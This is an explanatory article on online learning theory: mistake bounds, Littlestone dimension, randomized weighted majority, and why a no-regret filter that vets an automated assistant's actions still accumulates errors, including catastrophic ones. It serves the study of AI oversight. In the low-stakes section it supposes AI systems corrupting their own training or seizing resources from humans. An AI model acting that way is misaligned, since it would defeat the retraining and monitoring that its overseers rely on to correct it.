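# No-regret learning with an imperfect best hypothesis, and what it means when some errors are catastrophic

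## Online learning, mistakes and regret

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies predictions made one after another. A program predicts, finds out whether it was right, adjusts, and predicts again, and its mistakes count from the first round. Under very weak assumptions, the field's best-known guarantees ensure that the program does almost as well, on average, as the best rule in some fixed collection, whatever the data. Yet a program can satisfy such a guarantee and keep making errors forever. If the best rule in the collection is wrong once in a hundred cases, a program that matches it makes about 10,000 errors in a million cases and about 20,000 in two million. How much these errors matter depends on how much harm a single one can do.

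### One round at a time

Suppose a company lets an automated assistant work on its computers and puts a second program, the filter, between the assistant and the machines. The assistant proposes actions one at a time (delete a file, pay an invoice, send an email), and the filter must allow or block each of them. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, a survey of the field, breaks every online problem into rounds of the same shape. For the filter, a round goes like this:

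1. An input arrives: the proposed action, with whatever information accompanies it.
2. The filter predicts a label, "safe" or "harmful", and allows or blocks the action accordingly.
3. The true label comes out. Say that a human reviewer examines every action afterwards, including the blocked ones.
4. The filter incurs a loss, which is 0 if the prediction was right and 1 if it was wrong.

After T rounds, the total loss is the number of mistakes. There is no separate training set. *Lecture 14* of a course on learning theory (Krishnamurthy, 2017) explains that every example is first a test case and then a training case.

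The theory also makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Classical statistics would assume that future actions resemble past ones in some stable way. Here the sequence can be anything, including one that an opponent designs after studying the filter, much as spammers adapt to spam filters. Without some further restriction, an opponent can force T mistakes in T rounds by proposing the same action every time, waiting for the filter's decision and declaring the opposite label correct.

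The restriction comes from a *hypothesis class*, a fixed set of prediction rules that the learner knows in advance. A rule for the filter is any function from proposed actions to the two labels, such as "harmful if it touches the payroll folder, otherwise safe". When the class is finite, N is the number of rules in it.

A sequence is *realizable* if at least one rule in the class gives the true label in every round. The filter can rely on such a rule existing, but isn't told which one it is. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, so every rule may be wrong some of the time. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) covers the cases in between by defining a sequence as k-realizable if some rule makes at most k mistakes on it, so k = 0 is the realizable case.

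### Halving

Suppose a sequence is realizable by a class of 1,024 rules. The obvious method is to follow any rule that has fitted all the labels so far until it errs, and then switch to another that still fits. Every mistake eliminates at least one rule, so this method makes at most 1,023 mistakes, a finite but weak bound.

The halving algorithm uses the same information much better. It works as follows.

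1. Keep a list of the rules that have agreed with every true label so far. At the start the list holds all 1,024.
2. When an action arrives, count how many rules on the list label it safe and how many label it harmful.
3. Predict the majority label, and break ties either way.
4. When the true label comes out, strike off every rule that had the other one.

When the filter makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list are also wrong, because the filter predicts the majority label. Step 4 removes those rules, so one mistake leaves at most 512 rules, two leave at most 256, and ten leave at most one. By assumption, one rule is always right and so is never removed. After ten mistakes it is the only rule left, and the filter makes no more mistakes. In general, m mistakes leave at most N/2ᵐ rules. At least one rule must remain, so m is at most log₂ N. With a million rules, the filter makes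 at most 19 mistakes. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, gave this proof and credited the idea of repeated halving to earlier work that goes back to Barzdin and Freivald in 1972.

The bound does not depend on T, so the filter will make at most ten mistakes however long it runs and whatever the opponent does. However, the bound does not limit when those mistakes occur. An opponent can propose one familiar action for years before introducing something on which the surviving rules disagree, a possibility that Littlestone himself raises. So even in this very favourable setting, nobody can name a round after which the filter will make no more mistakes.

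### The Littlestone dimension

For some classes log₂ N is far too pessimistic. Suppose there are 1,024 possible commands, exactly one of them is harmful, and the class holds one rule for each candidate. The follow-any-surviving-rule method can go wrong 1,023 times here, blocking one innocent command after another. Halving makes at most one mistake, because almost all the surviving rules label any new command safe, and the first "harmful" label identifies the right rule at once. (If the filter breaks ties in favour of allowing, that one mistake is letting the harmful command through. The count is as low as any deterministic method can guarantee, and the error is still the one the company installed the filter to prevent.)

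The quantity that gives the right number for every class comes from a picture of the opponent's options. Consider four rules and three actions, in a pattern that follows an illustration by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*:

| Rule | Delete a log file | Email a report | Install an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | either |
| B | safe | harmful | either |
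| C | harmful | either | safe |
| D | harmful | either | harmful |

The opponent first proposes to delete the log file. If the filter blocks the deletion, the opponent declares it safe, which leaves rules A and B, and then proposes the email. If the filter allows the deletion, the opponent declares it harmful, which leaves rules C and D, and then proposes the update. Either way, the two remaining rules disagree about the second action, so the opponent can declare the filter wrong again. The filter has then made two mistakes, and one of the four rules still fits both labels, so the sequence is realizable.

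The opponent's plan can be drawn as a tree with an action at each branching point and a true label on each branch. A class *shatters* such a tree if, for every path from the root to the end, some rule in the class agrees with all the labels on that path. The *Littlestone dimension* d is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that the class shatters. In the example, d is 2. It can't be more, because a tree of depth 3 has eight paths and would need eight different rules. Littlestone used the term "mistake trees", and the name "Littlestone dimension" seems to date from the paper by Ben-David and colleagues, according to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020).

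An opponent with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner. Littlestone also proved that if no deeper tree exists, a learner using his Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes. Like halving, the algorithm splits its list of remaining rules into those that label the new action safe and those that label it harmful. It then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas halving chooses the group with more rules.

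Every mistake lowers the dimension of the list by at least one. To see why, suppose the list has dimension d, the prediction is wrong, and the group that survives still has dimension d. The group that the algorithm preferred had a dimension at least as large, so it had dimension d too. Each group then shatters a tree of depth d. Placing the current action at the top and hanging one of these trees from each branch gives a tree of depth d + 1 that the whole list shatters, which contradicts the list having dimension d. After d mistakes, therefore, no two surviving rules disagree about anything. The optimal worst case for a deterministic learner is exactly d mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues observe that randomizing the predictions does not help much, since an opponent can still force d/2 mistakes in expectation.

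A finite class always has d at most log₂ N. The one-harmful-command class has d = 1 however many commands there are, but a class of spending limits can reach the upper bound. Suppose payments come in whole dollars from 1 to 1,023, and each rule labels a payment harmful if it exceeds some limit from 0 to 1,023, which again gives 1,024 rules. The opponent proposes a payment of 512, then 256 or 768, and so on by bisection, declares the filter wrong each time, and forces ten mistakes. If payments and limits can be any real numbers, the opponent can continue bisecting forever. Even though each rule is just a single limit, this class has infinite Littlestone dimension and therefore no finite mistake bound.

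### When every rule is sometimes wrong

All of this depends on one rule being right in every round. Suppose instead that the best of the 1,024 rules is right 99 times in 100. The first time it errs, halving removes it permanently, and the filter continues with worse rules that have not erred yet. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) points out that halving eventually eliminates every rule, leaving nothing to base a prediction on.

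Their solution is to lower the weights of rules that err instead of deleting them. Every rule starts with weight 1. The filter adds up the weights on each side and predicts the label with the larger total. When it makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each rule that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1, say ½. A factor of 0 gives the halving algorithm. With a larger factor, no single error can remove a rule, and a rule that is usually right ends up with most of the weight. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that the number of mistakes is at most a constant times (log N + M*), where M* is the number of mistakes the best rule makes on the same sequence.

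So the algorithm survives, but M* is now part of the bound, and M* can grow with T. Ben-David and colleagues state flatly that in the unrealizable case no finite bound on the number of mistakes exists. The reason that Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *Agnostic Online learnability*, gives is that even the best hypothesis may make many mistakes. This is the right intuition, though it isn't quite a proof, since a learner might in principle beat every rule in its class. Random labels close the gap. If a fair coin settles the true label in each round, independently of everything else, then any filter whatsoever expects T/2 mistakes. Whatever bound someone proposes, a long enough run of coin tosses will break it. (This rules out a bound that holds for all sequences. On some particular sequence the filter may well stop making mistakes.)

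### Regret

If the number of mistakes has no ceiling, a theorist who wants to prove anything has to measure something else. The usual choice is to compare the learner with the best it could have done by sticking to one rule. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis on the same sequence. With m for the learner's mistakes,

regret = m − M*.

If the filter makes 160 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and the best rule makes 100, the regret is 60, or 0.006 per round. Regret extends the mistake count, since on a realizable sequence the best rule makes no mistakes (M* = 0) and the two measures are equal.

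The best rule is the best in hindsight, so nobody could have identified it at the start. It may still be a poor rule, because it only has to be at least as good as the others in the class. Regret compares the learner with this rule on the inputs that actually occurred. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the standard model does this even when the learner's earlier actions influence later inputs. If the filter wrongly allows an action in March and this changes what the assistant proposes in April, regret is still calculated on the actual April proposals, not on those the assistant would have made under the best rule.

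Theorists hope to prove that regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round tends to zero. An algorithm with this property is called a *no-regret* algorithm, a slightly misleading name, since its total regret may increase without limit.

Cover found an obstacle to even this weaker aim in 1965. If the class contains only the two rules "always safe" and "always harmful", an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the label can make the filter wrong in all T rounds. One of the two rules must be correct in at least half of the rounds, so the better rule makes at most T/2 mistakes and the regret is at least T/2. This class has Littlestone dimension 1, so it is about as easy to learn as any class with more than one rule can be.

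Avoiding this problem requires that the environment fix the true label before it sees the prediction and that the learner be allowed to randomize, for instance by allowing an action with probability 0.7. Regret then means expected regret. Fixing the label first doesn't help a deterministic filter, because an opponent who knows the program can work out its decision beforehand. Under these two conditions, sublinear regret is again possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension d is finite, a classical result that *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) restates. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) records that the best achievable regret is then of order √(dT). When d is infinite, as with the real-valued spending limits, an opponent can force regret of T/2 even on realizable sequences, according to *Learning with Simulators* (2026).

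### Catastrophe

So far, every mistake has counted as 1, however serious it is. This is plainly artificial for the filter. If it blocks a harmless email, someone complains and resends it ten minutes later. If it allows the assistant to delete the only copy of the customer database, no number of correct decisions afterwards will bring the database back.

A *catastrophe* here is an error that causes a loss later performance cannot make up for. Plaut and colleagues use the word similarly, for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, the crash of a robotic vehicle, and society-scale disasters. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with Catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The definitions can differ in some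 cases, since a small loss may be permanent yet tolerable, but they agree that the pedestrian and database examples are catastrophes.

The definition of regret doesn't distinguish catastrophic errors from other errors. Plaut and colleagues conclude that anyone who aims for sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible, because sublinear regret permits any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average regret per round goes to zero.

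## Why total errors keep growing while regret per round vanishes

Regret is m − M*, so moving M* to the other side gives

m = M* + regret.

If the best rule errs at a rate ε, then M* = εT, and dividing by T gives

m/T = ε + regret/T.

A no-regret algorithm shrinks regret/T towards zero but does not reduce ε. In the worst case, the filter's error rate therefore approaches ε, and its total errors keep growing as it runs.

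This arithmetic doesn't determine how quickly regret per round falls for an actual algorithm, or whether a better algorithm could also eliminate the εT term.

### Randomized weighted majority

The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth always follows the heavier side. Its randomized version treats the weights as probabilities instead. In the form that Ben-David and colleagues use, it runs like this:

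1. Every rule starts with weight 1, so the total weight is N.
2. When an action arrives, the filter works out what share of the total weight belongs to rules that label it harmful. If the share is 30%, the filter blocks the action with probability 0.3.
3. When the true label comes out, the filter multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a positive number, the *learning rate*. It does this in every round, including those in which its own prediction was right.

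To bound the mistakes, follow the total weight. Let p be the share of the weight that belongs to rules that are wrong in a given round. Then p is also the probability that the filter errs in that round, and the sum of these p's over all rounds is its expected number of mistakes, E[m]. Step 3 shrinks the wrong share by e^(−η) and leaves the rest alone, so it multiplies the total weight by

1 − (1 − e^(−η))p, which is at most exp(−(1 − e^(−η))p),

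because 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x). Multiplying these factors over T rounds shows that the final total is at most N · exp(−(1 − e^(−η))E[m]). The more mistakes the filter expects to make, the less weight can remain.

The best rule sets a floor under that remainder. It has been wrong M* times, so it still has weight e^(−ηM*), and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Hence

e^(−ηM*) ≤ N · exp(−(1 − e^(−η))E[m]).

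Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

E[m] ≤ (ηM* + ln N) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is the form that Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, quote.

The choice of η now matters a great deal. If each error halves a rule's weight (η = ln 2), the bound is about 1.39M* + 2 ln N. This allows the regret itself to grow in proportion to M*, so it isn't a no-regret guarantee at all. A gentler penalty brings the factor in front of M* closer to 1, but it also inflates the ln N term, since the filter takes longer to turn away from bad rules. Ben-David and colleagues balance the two with η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / M*)). Substituting this value, and using the fact that ln x ≤ (x − 1/x)/2 whenever x ≥ 1, turns the bound into

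E[m] ≤ M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N.

The last term covers the extra errors made while searching for the best rule, even if that rule is perfect. The middle term appears because an imperfect best rule is harder to tell apart from the other rules, so the filter has to penalize errors lightly and needs more rounds to distinguish them. With 1,000 rules, the recommended η cuts a rule's weight by about 10% per error when M* = 1,000 and by less than 0.4% when M* = 1,000,000.

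This choice of η depends on M*, which the learner doesn't know in advance. The standard remedy is to start with a small guess for M*, then double the guess and restart whenever the best rule's mistakes exceed it. Filmus and colleagues construct an algorithm that needs no such guess and has only a slightly larger regret term, but they leave open what the best possible bound is for a learner that doesn't know M*.

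### A thousand rules and a billion actions

Suppose the filter has 1,000 rules and the best of them is wrong once in 1,000 actions. The bound then works out as follows.

| Actions (T) | Best rule's mistakes (M*) | Bound on the filter's expected mistakes | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12 | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,124 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,003,700 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

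From the second row to the third, the bound on regret per round falls by a factor of about 33, while the bound on mistakes rises by a factor of nearly 900. Both changes follow from the same formula, in which regret grows roughly like the square root of T, slowly enough for regret per round to vanish, while M* grows like T.

Regret's share of the bound also shrinks as the number of actions grows. Regret makes up about nine tenths of the bound in the first row, but M* exceeds regret after roughly 26,000 actions. At a billion actions, M* accounts for 99.6% of the bound, so eliminating regret entirely would lower the bound only from 1,003,700 to 1,000,000.

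If the company's assistant proposes a million actions a day, it reaches the last row in under three years. The bound allows 1,124 mistakes on the first day and grows by about 1,002 on the thousandth. Almost everything that the filter could gain by finding the best rule, it has gained by then, and it still makes about a thousand mistakes a day. (The count treats a delayed email and a deleted database alike.)

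Ben-David and colleagues also give the more familiar guarantee that regret is at most √(½T ln N). For a million actions this is about 1,860, compared with 124 from the bound above. The familiar bound is larger because it must also hold for classes in which every rule is poor. When the best rule is good, the bound with M* is tighter, so it is fairer to use when estimating how many errors remain.

### Why a better algorithm can't remove the linear term

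So far this is only an upper bound for one algorithm. Perhaps a different algorithm would make far fewer mistakes whenever ε is fixed.

No algorithm can keep total errors from growing in proportion to T on every sequence, as an example with two rules shows. Suppose both rules are right about everything except emails with encrypted attachments. One rule labels all of these harmful and the other labels all of them safe. Such emails make up 2εT of the T actions, and a fair coin toss decides whether each one is harmful, independently of anything the filter can observe. Any filter is then wrong about each of these emails with probability ½, however much data or computing power it has, so its expected number of mistakes on them is εT.

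The two rules disagree on each of these emails, so exactly one of them is wrong each time. Together they make 2εT mistakes, so the better rule makes at most εT and has an error rate of at most ε. Every learner makes at least εT mistakes in expectation.

With ε = 0.1% and a million actions, there are 2,000 such emails, and the filter makes 1,000 mistakes on average. Whichever rule does better in hindsight averages about 982, because 2,000 tosses seldom split evenly. The regret is only about 18, even though the filter makes about a thousand mistakes.

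Total errors grow linearly with k even when the class contains only one rule. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin for every label until that rule has erred k times. This takes 2k rounds on average, and any learner is expected to err in half of them. Filmus and colleagues show that the best worst-case guarantee here is exactly k mistakes, for both deterministic and randomized learners. The learner has nothing to identify, so it could follow the rule from the first round and have zero regret, but it would still make k mistakes. Faster learning therefore can't reduce the linear term.

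In these examples, the labels can't be determined from the inputs. The problem is different and easier when a rule is correct but random noise corrupts the reported labels, because the learner can sometimes learn the rule despite the noise.

Regret can't be eliminated in the worst case either. Ben-David and colleagues prove this with an opponent who uses a shattered tree whose depth is the Littlestone dimension d. The opponent divides the T rounds into d equal blocks. In every round of the first block, it proposes the action at the top of the tree and tosses a coin for the label. It then moves down the branch for whichever label came up more often and does the same with the next action. Because the labels are random, the learner expects T/2 mistakes. But because the class shatters the tree, some rule in it agrees with the more frequent label in every block, and on average that rule makes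 at least √(T/(8d)) fewer mistakes per block than the learner. Over d blocks, the expected regret is therefore at least √(dT/8).

### The tight bound

The argument with coin tosses fixes the leading term, and the tree argument shows that some regret has to accompany it. Filmus and colleagues put the two together. If the best rule makes at most M* mistakes, the smallest expected number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee is

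M* + Θ(√(M*d) + d).

Θ means that the true value lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. The formula has the same form as the weighted majority bound, with d in place of ln N, so it also covers infinite classes as long as d is finite. The coefficient of M* is exactly 1.

One example is the class of rules that flag any action taken during one unbroken stretch of the day, measured in whole hours. There are 301 such rules, including the one that flags nothing. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) determines the exact Littlestone dimension of classes like this one, and its formula gives d = 7 for 24 hourly slots. If the best rule makes M = 1,000,000 mistakes, √(M*d) is about 2,600. Even if the hidden constant were 10, the regret would be under 3% of the total mistakes.

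For two rules, Filmus and colleagues obtain an exact value. The optimal number of expected mistakes when the better rule makes at most k is

k + (k + ½) · C(2k, k) / 4^k,

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of 2k. This is close to k + √(k/π). It comes to about 1,018 mistakes for k = 1,000 and about 1,000,564 for k = 1,000,000. The opponent's strategy is again to toss coins on inputs where the rules disagree, stopping when one rule has used up its allowance of k mistakes exactly and the other has exceeded it.

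Brânzei and Peres show that when the best rule makes few mistakes compared with log N, the learner's expected number of mistakes is about log₄ N in the worst case. With 1,024 rules, one of them perfect, an optimal randomized learner expects exactly five mistakes, half of the ten that halving might make. Nearly all of these mistakes come from finding the right rule, and they stop growing. Once M* is proportional to T, the mistakes made in finding the best rule are negligible compared with M*.

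#### How quickly the mistakes can come

These bounds don't limit the number of rounds, so they might seem too pessimistic. Filmus and colleagues note that if an opponent needed a thousand rounds to force each mistake, the learner would err once in a thousand examples, which they call "rather good".

Let M be the optimal number of expected mistakes when the number of rounds is unlimited. They then prove that in any game of more than 2M rounds, the opponent can already force at least M − √(8M ln M) − 1 expected mistakes. For M = 1,000, that is at least about 764 mistakes in just over 2,000 rounds. In shorter games, the learner can do little better than guessing.

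The same result also helps prove the tight bound. Earlier work had shown that regret is at most of order √(dT). Since about 2M rounds are enough for the worst case, a multiple of M can replace T, which leaves an inequality with M on both sides. Solving it gives a regret bound of order √(M*d) + d.

The company can infer little from a low average about when errors will occur. The best rule could be right about 998,000 actions out of a million and no better than chance on the other 2,000, which could all arrive in one afternoon. Its overall error rate would still be 0.1%. During that afternoon the filter would be wrong about half the time, yet its regret over the million actions could still be tiny.

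#### Deterministic learners

In the worst case, a filter that doesn't randomize makes about twice as many mistakes as one that does. If Cover's opponent, with its two constant rules, plays 2k + 1 rounds, the filter makes 2k + 1 mistakes and the better rule makes at most k. Filmus and colleagues, relying partly on a lower bound by Littlestone and Warmuth, derive a general bound for deterministic learners of 2M* + Θ(d) + O(√(M*d)), where O marks an upper limit up to a constant factor.

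For the hardest class of 1,000 rules and M* = 1,000, an opponent can force any deterministic filter to make at least 2,009 mistakes, so its regret is at least as large as M*. Randomized weighted majority makes at most 1,124 mistakes in expectation. In general, according to *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best rule. Filmus and colleagues point out that doubling turns an error rate of 25% into 50%, the same as random guessing.

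#### Recent improvements

Researchers were still sharpening these results in 2026, and the improvements concern the regret term.

- Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, settle the case of more than two labels. Even with infinitely many possible labels, the optimal regret is of order √(dT), without the extra logarithmic factor in earlier bounds.
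- Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, look at the opponent's side, in games that last either a fixed or a random number of rounds. They prove that with six or more rules, the opponent has no optimal strategy that depends only on how the rules currently rank. The distances between their records matter too.
- Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, ask what happens when the learner can't afford the computation. The algorithms behind the tight bounds are intractable in general, so their learner has access to the rules only through a limited number of queries to an optimization procedure.

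The last of these shows that sublinear regret is not guaranteed. If the number of queries Q grows more slowly than √T, the regret is at least of order T/Q, even for some classes with d = 1. A learner limited to a fixed number of queries therefore has regret proportional to T, and its total errors contain two linear terms, one from the best rule's errors and one from the learner's limited computing power.

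None of this work lowers the coefficient of M*. The example with a single rule shows that no theorem of the same kind could, because a guarantee that holds for every sequence with M* mistakes must also hold for sequences of coin tosses.

### Sequences on which the learner does better

A bound that holds for every sequence may be far above the number of errors the learner makes on a particular one. Total errors can grow in proportion to T under this guarantee, but they may also grow more slowly.

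Suppose the class has three rules, each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs. At most one rule errs on any input, so the majority vote of all three is always right. Over 10,000 rounds with inputs spread evenly, the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes and the vote makes none, so the vote's regret is −1,000.

Whether a filter benefits depends on its algorithm, and here the deterministic weighted majority algorithm does better than the randomized one, even though the randomized one has a far better worst-case guarantee. The deterministic algorithm starts with equal weights and follows the majority. It is right in the first round, and because it changes the weights only after a mistake, they stay equal and it never makes one. The randomized algorithm makes at least 1,000 mistakes on average.

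That last figure follows from the total-weight argument with its bounds reversed. Every rule errs at least M* times, so the final weight is at most N · e^(−ηM*). A round in which the filter errs with probability p multiplies the total weight by at least e^(−ηp), because the straight line between two points of an exponential curve lies above the curve. The final weight is therefore at least N · e^(−ηE[m]), so E[m] ≥ M*. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives the general version of this inequality, which holds on every sequence for any constant learning rate. With three rules and M* = 1,000, the upper bound is about 1,048, so the randomized filter's expected mistakes lie between 1,000 and 1,048 on a sequence where a simple vote makes none. *Lower Bounds on Individual Sequence Regret* (Gofer and Mansour, 2016) gives lower bounds on this algorithm's regret that depend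 on how much the rules' losses vary over the sequence.

The difference comes from how the two algorithms use the rules. Blocking with probability 0.3 when 30% of the weight favours blocking is equivalent to picking one rule at random and following it. A learner that always acts on a single rule from its class is called *proper*. A vote is usually improper, because the majority of three rules may not match any of the three. Restricting a learner to be proper can lead to more mistakes even when a perfect rule exists. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) proves that a randomized proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to order d log T on realizable sequences and that, for some classes, it can do no better. An improper learner can keep its mistakes to d, however large T is.

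Voting won't necessarily help the company. If the three rules all err on the same tenth of the inputs, the vote errs there too. Whether the rules' errors overlap isn't known in advance. M* is the same either way, and regret bounds of this kind don't measure the overlap.

The linear growth also depends on the best rule continuing to err. If M* levels off at 20, the learner's expected mistakes level off too, and if M* grows like √T, their growth slows. A fixed ε is an assumption about the rules and the inputs rather than a theorem of online learning. It is a natural assumption for a filter whose rules miss a recurring feature of the world.

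Finally, the coin-toss arguments only work if new inputs keep arriving or the same input can have different labels at different times. Suppose each input has one fixed label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) analyses a learner for this case that picks any rule in the class, follows it on inputs it hasn't seen, and repeats the recorded label on those it has. If no two rules in the class disagree on more than K inputs, this learner's regret is at most K for every T, rather than growing like √T.

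Remembering the correct label for each past action also limits total errors. If the assistant proposes only 10,000 distinct actions, and each is always safe or always harmful, a filter with this memory makes at most 10,000 mistakes however long it runs. But an assistant that writes new emails and code every day will soon propose actions that aren't on any such list. The label may also depend on information the filter doesn't have. Deleting a file can be safe on Monday, when a backup exists, and harmful on Tuesday, when the backup is gone. If the filter's input doesn't mention the backup, remembering Monday's label causes a mistake on Tuesday.

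## The view that average performance is enough when no single error is decisive

With an error rate of 0.1% and a million actions a day, the company's filter makes about a thousand mistakes a day and gets about 999,000 actions right. Both totals grow with T. Suppose each correct decision saves five cents' worth of someone's time and each mistake costs ten dollars to fix. The filter then saves $49,950 a day, and its mistakes cost $10,000. After ten years the mistakes have cost the company over $36 million, but it is still about $146 million better off than it would have been without the filter.

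In general, if a correct decision is worth b and a mistake costs c, the expected gain per round is

(1 − ε)b − εc,

which is positive whenever c/b is below (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1%, a mistake may cost up to 999 times what a correct decision earns. T doesn't appear in this condition, so a filter that is worth running for a day is worth running for a decade. Anyone who switches it off to stop the total number of errors from growing also gives up benefits that outweigh them. When Filmus and colleagues call one mistake per thousand examples "rather good", they are talking about an average of this kind. Besides, the company would have to replace the filter with something, and human reviewers also make more mistakes the more they review.

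The calculation uses only the average cost of a mistake, and rare, expensive mistakes can reverse its result. If one mistake in a million costs $100 million, the average cost rises by about $100, and the filter's expected loss is about $60,000 a day. At a thousand mistakes a day, a $100 million mistake happens about once every 1,000 days, so the company's accounts would probably look good for the first year.

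The argument therefore holds only if the damage a single decision can do is limited. In 2021, Christiano worked out what such a limit would make possible.

### The low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This is a strong assumption because it requires, among other things, that all the AI systems in the world couldn't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans. If they tried, retraining would have to change their behaviour before anything irreversible happened.

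He doesn't claim that the world is like this. He splits alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. He starts with the low-stakes part because he can define it precisely. It is also easier, because the system doesn't have to handle unfamiliar inputs correctly the first time. When the assistant begins to propose new kinds of actions, the filter does badly until the engineers retrain it on those actions, but its errors in the meantime do little total harm.

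The formal version has three ingredients:

- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at time t and an aligned model makes all later decisions.
- ρ is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′), for any time t and any two outputs.
- ℓ is the retraining delay. Engineers can train the system on everything up to time t before it makes its decision at time t + ℓ.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρℓ√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved.

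Unlike ordinary regret, U_t accounts for how a decision changes later inputs. If a wrong decision in March leads to worse proposals in April, U_t counts the April losses as part of the loss from the March decision.

The costs of individual decisions then add up to the whole gap. Suppose an aligned model would achieve a utility of 100 over three decisions. The actual system's first output reduces what is still achievable to 98, its second is as good as the aligned model's, and its third reduces the total to 93. The losses are 2, 0 and 5, which sum to 7, the difference between 100 and 93. To see why this always works, write y_t for the actual output and y*_t for the aligned one. Acting at time t and being aligned from then on is the same as giving the aligned output at time t + 1, so in expectation

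U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t).

Neighbouring terms therefore cancel in the sum of the losses U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), leaving the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the system achieves. A learner that keeps the sum of its losses small also keeps this gap small.

The drawback is that ρ has to cover every later consequence of a decision. Deleting the customer database takes a second, but its contribution to ρ includes all the business the company loses afterwards.

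### How large the gap is

Suppose ρ = 1, ℓ = 1,000, the hidden constant is 1, and each decision is worth one unit, so the total value at stake is T. The bound is then 1,000√T.

| Decisions (T) | Bound on the gap | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 100% |
| 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 1% |

At a million actions a day, the company reaches the second row after 100 days and the third after about 27 years. But at that rate, a delay of 1,000 decisions lasts less than a minute and a half. If the engineers retrain the filter once a day, ℓ is a million, and the bound takes about 270,000 years to fall to 10% of the total value.

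Christiano's target is looser than it needs to be, though. The company could run ℓ separate learners in rotation, each making every ℓ-th decision. Each learner would have its feedback before its next turn, so in the standard theory its regret would be of order ρ√(T/ℓ), and all ℓ of them together would have a regret of order ρ√(ℓT). With daily retraining, the gap is then 10% after 100 days and 1% after 27 years. (The real constants are not 1. They depend on how rich the class of models is.)

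If we add a single decision that can lose 10⁹, ρ rises to 10⁹ because it has to cover the worst decision. The bound then exceeds the total value until T reaches 10²⁴. A fairer calculation keeps ρ = 1 for all the other decisions and adds 10⁹ in case this one goes wrong. At T = 10⁸, the loss could then be about ten times the total value. At T = 10¹⁰, the gap rises from 1% to 11%, and it falls to 0.2% at around T = 10¹².

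That recovery depends on such a decision never going wrong again. If such an error happens once in every 10¹⁰ decisions, the company permanently loses 10% of the value. And if the error puts the company out of business, it has no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

The bound also leaves out the aligned model's own mistakes. An aligned filter tries to block what the company would want blocked, but it can still misjudge an encrypted attachment. If it is wrong once in a thousand decisions, it makes 10⁷ mistakes in 10¹⁰ decisions, yet a system that matched it exactly would have a gap of zero. Under the low-stakes assumption, each mistake loses at most ρ, so together they lose at most 0.1% of the total value, but without that assumption a single mistake could delete the database.

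### Neural networks and imperfect feedback

The √T in Christiano's target comes from a theorem about gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. The theorem holds when the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Gradient descent's regret per round then falls like 1/√T, and *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) reports that this rate is also a lower bound.

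The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so the proof doesn't apply, but Christiano expects a similar bound. If gradient descent fails to find the best network, that failure limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so he suggests comparing the system with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that a regret bound requires little more. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he was prepared to change his mind if new ones weren't. He calls the argument heuristic, which seems fair.

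*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret bound for some neural networks. The bound compares the learner with the best network whose parameters lie close to their random starting values. In that region, the loss of a very wide network is nearly convex. Any fixed departure from convexity would add a term proportional to T to the regret, so the network has to be wide enough to keep this term small. For the bound to cover a network that can fit arbitrary labels to any ten well-separated inputs, each layer needs at least on the order of 10²⁴ neurons. So a lack of convexity doesn't rule out a regret bound in principle, but for networks that anyone can build, the case for low regret still rests on Christiano's heuristic argument.

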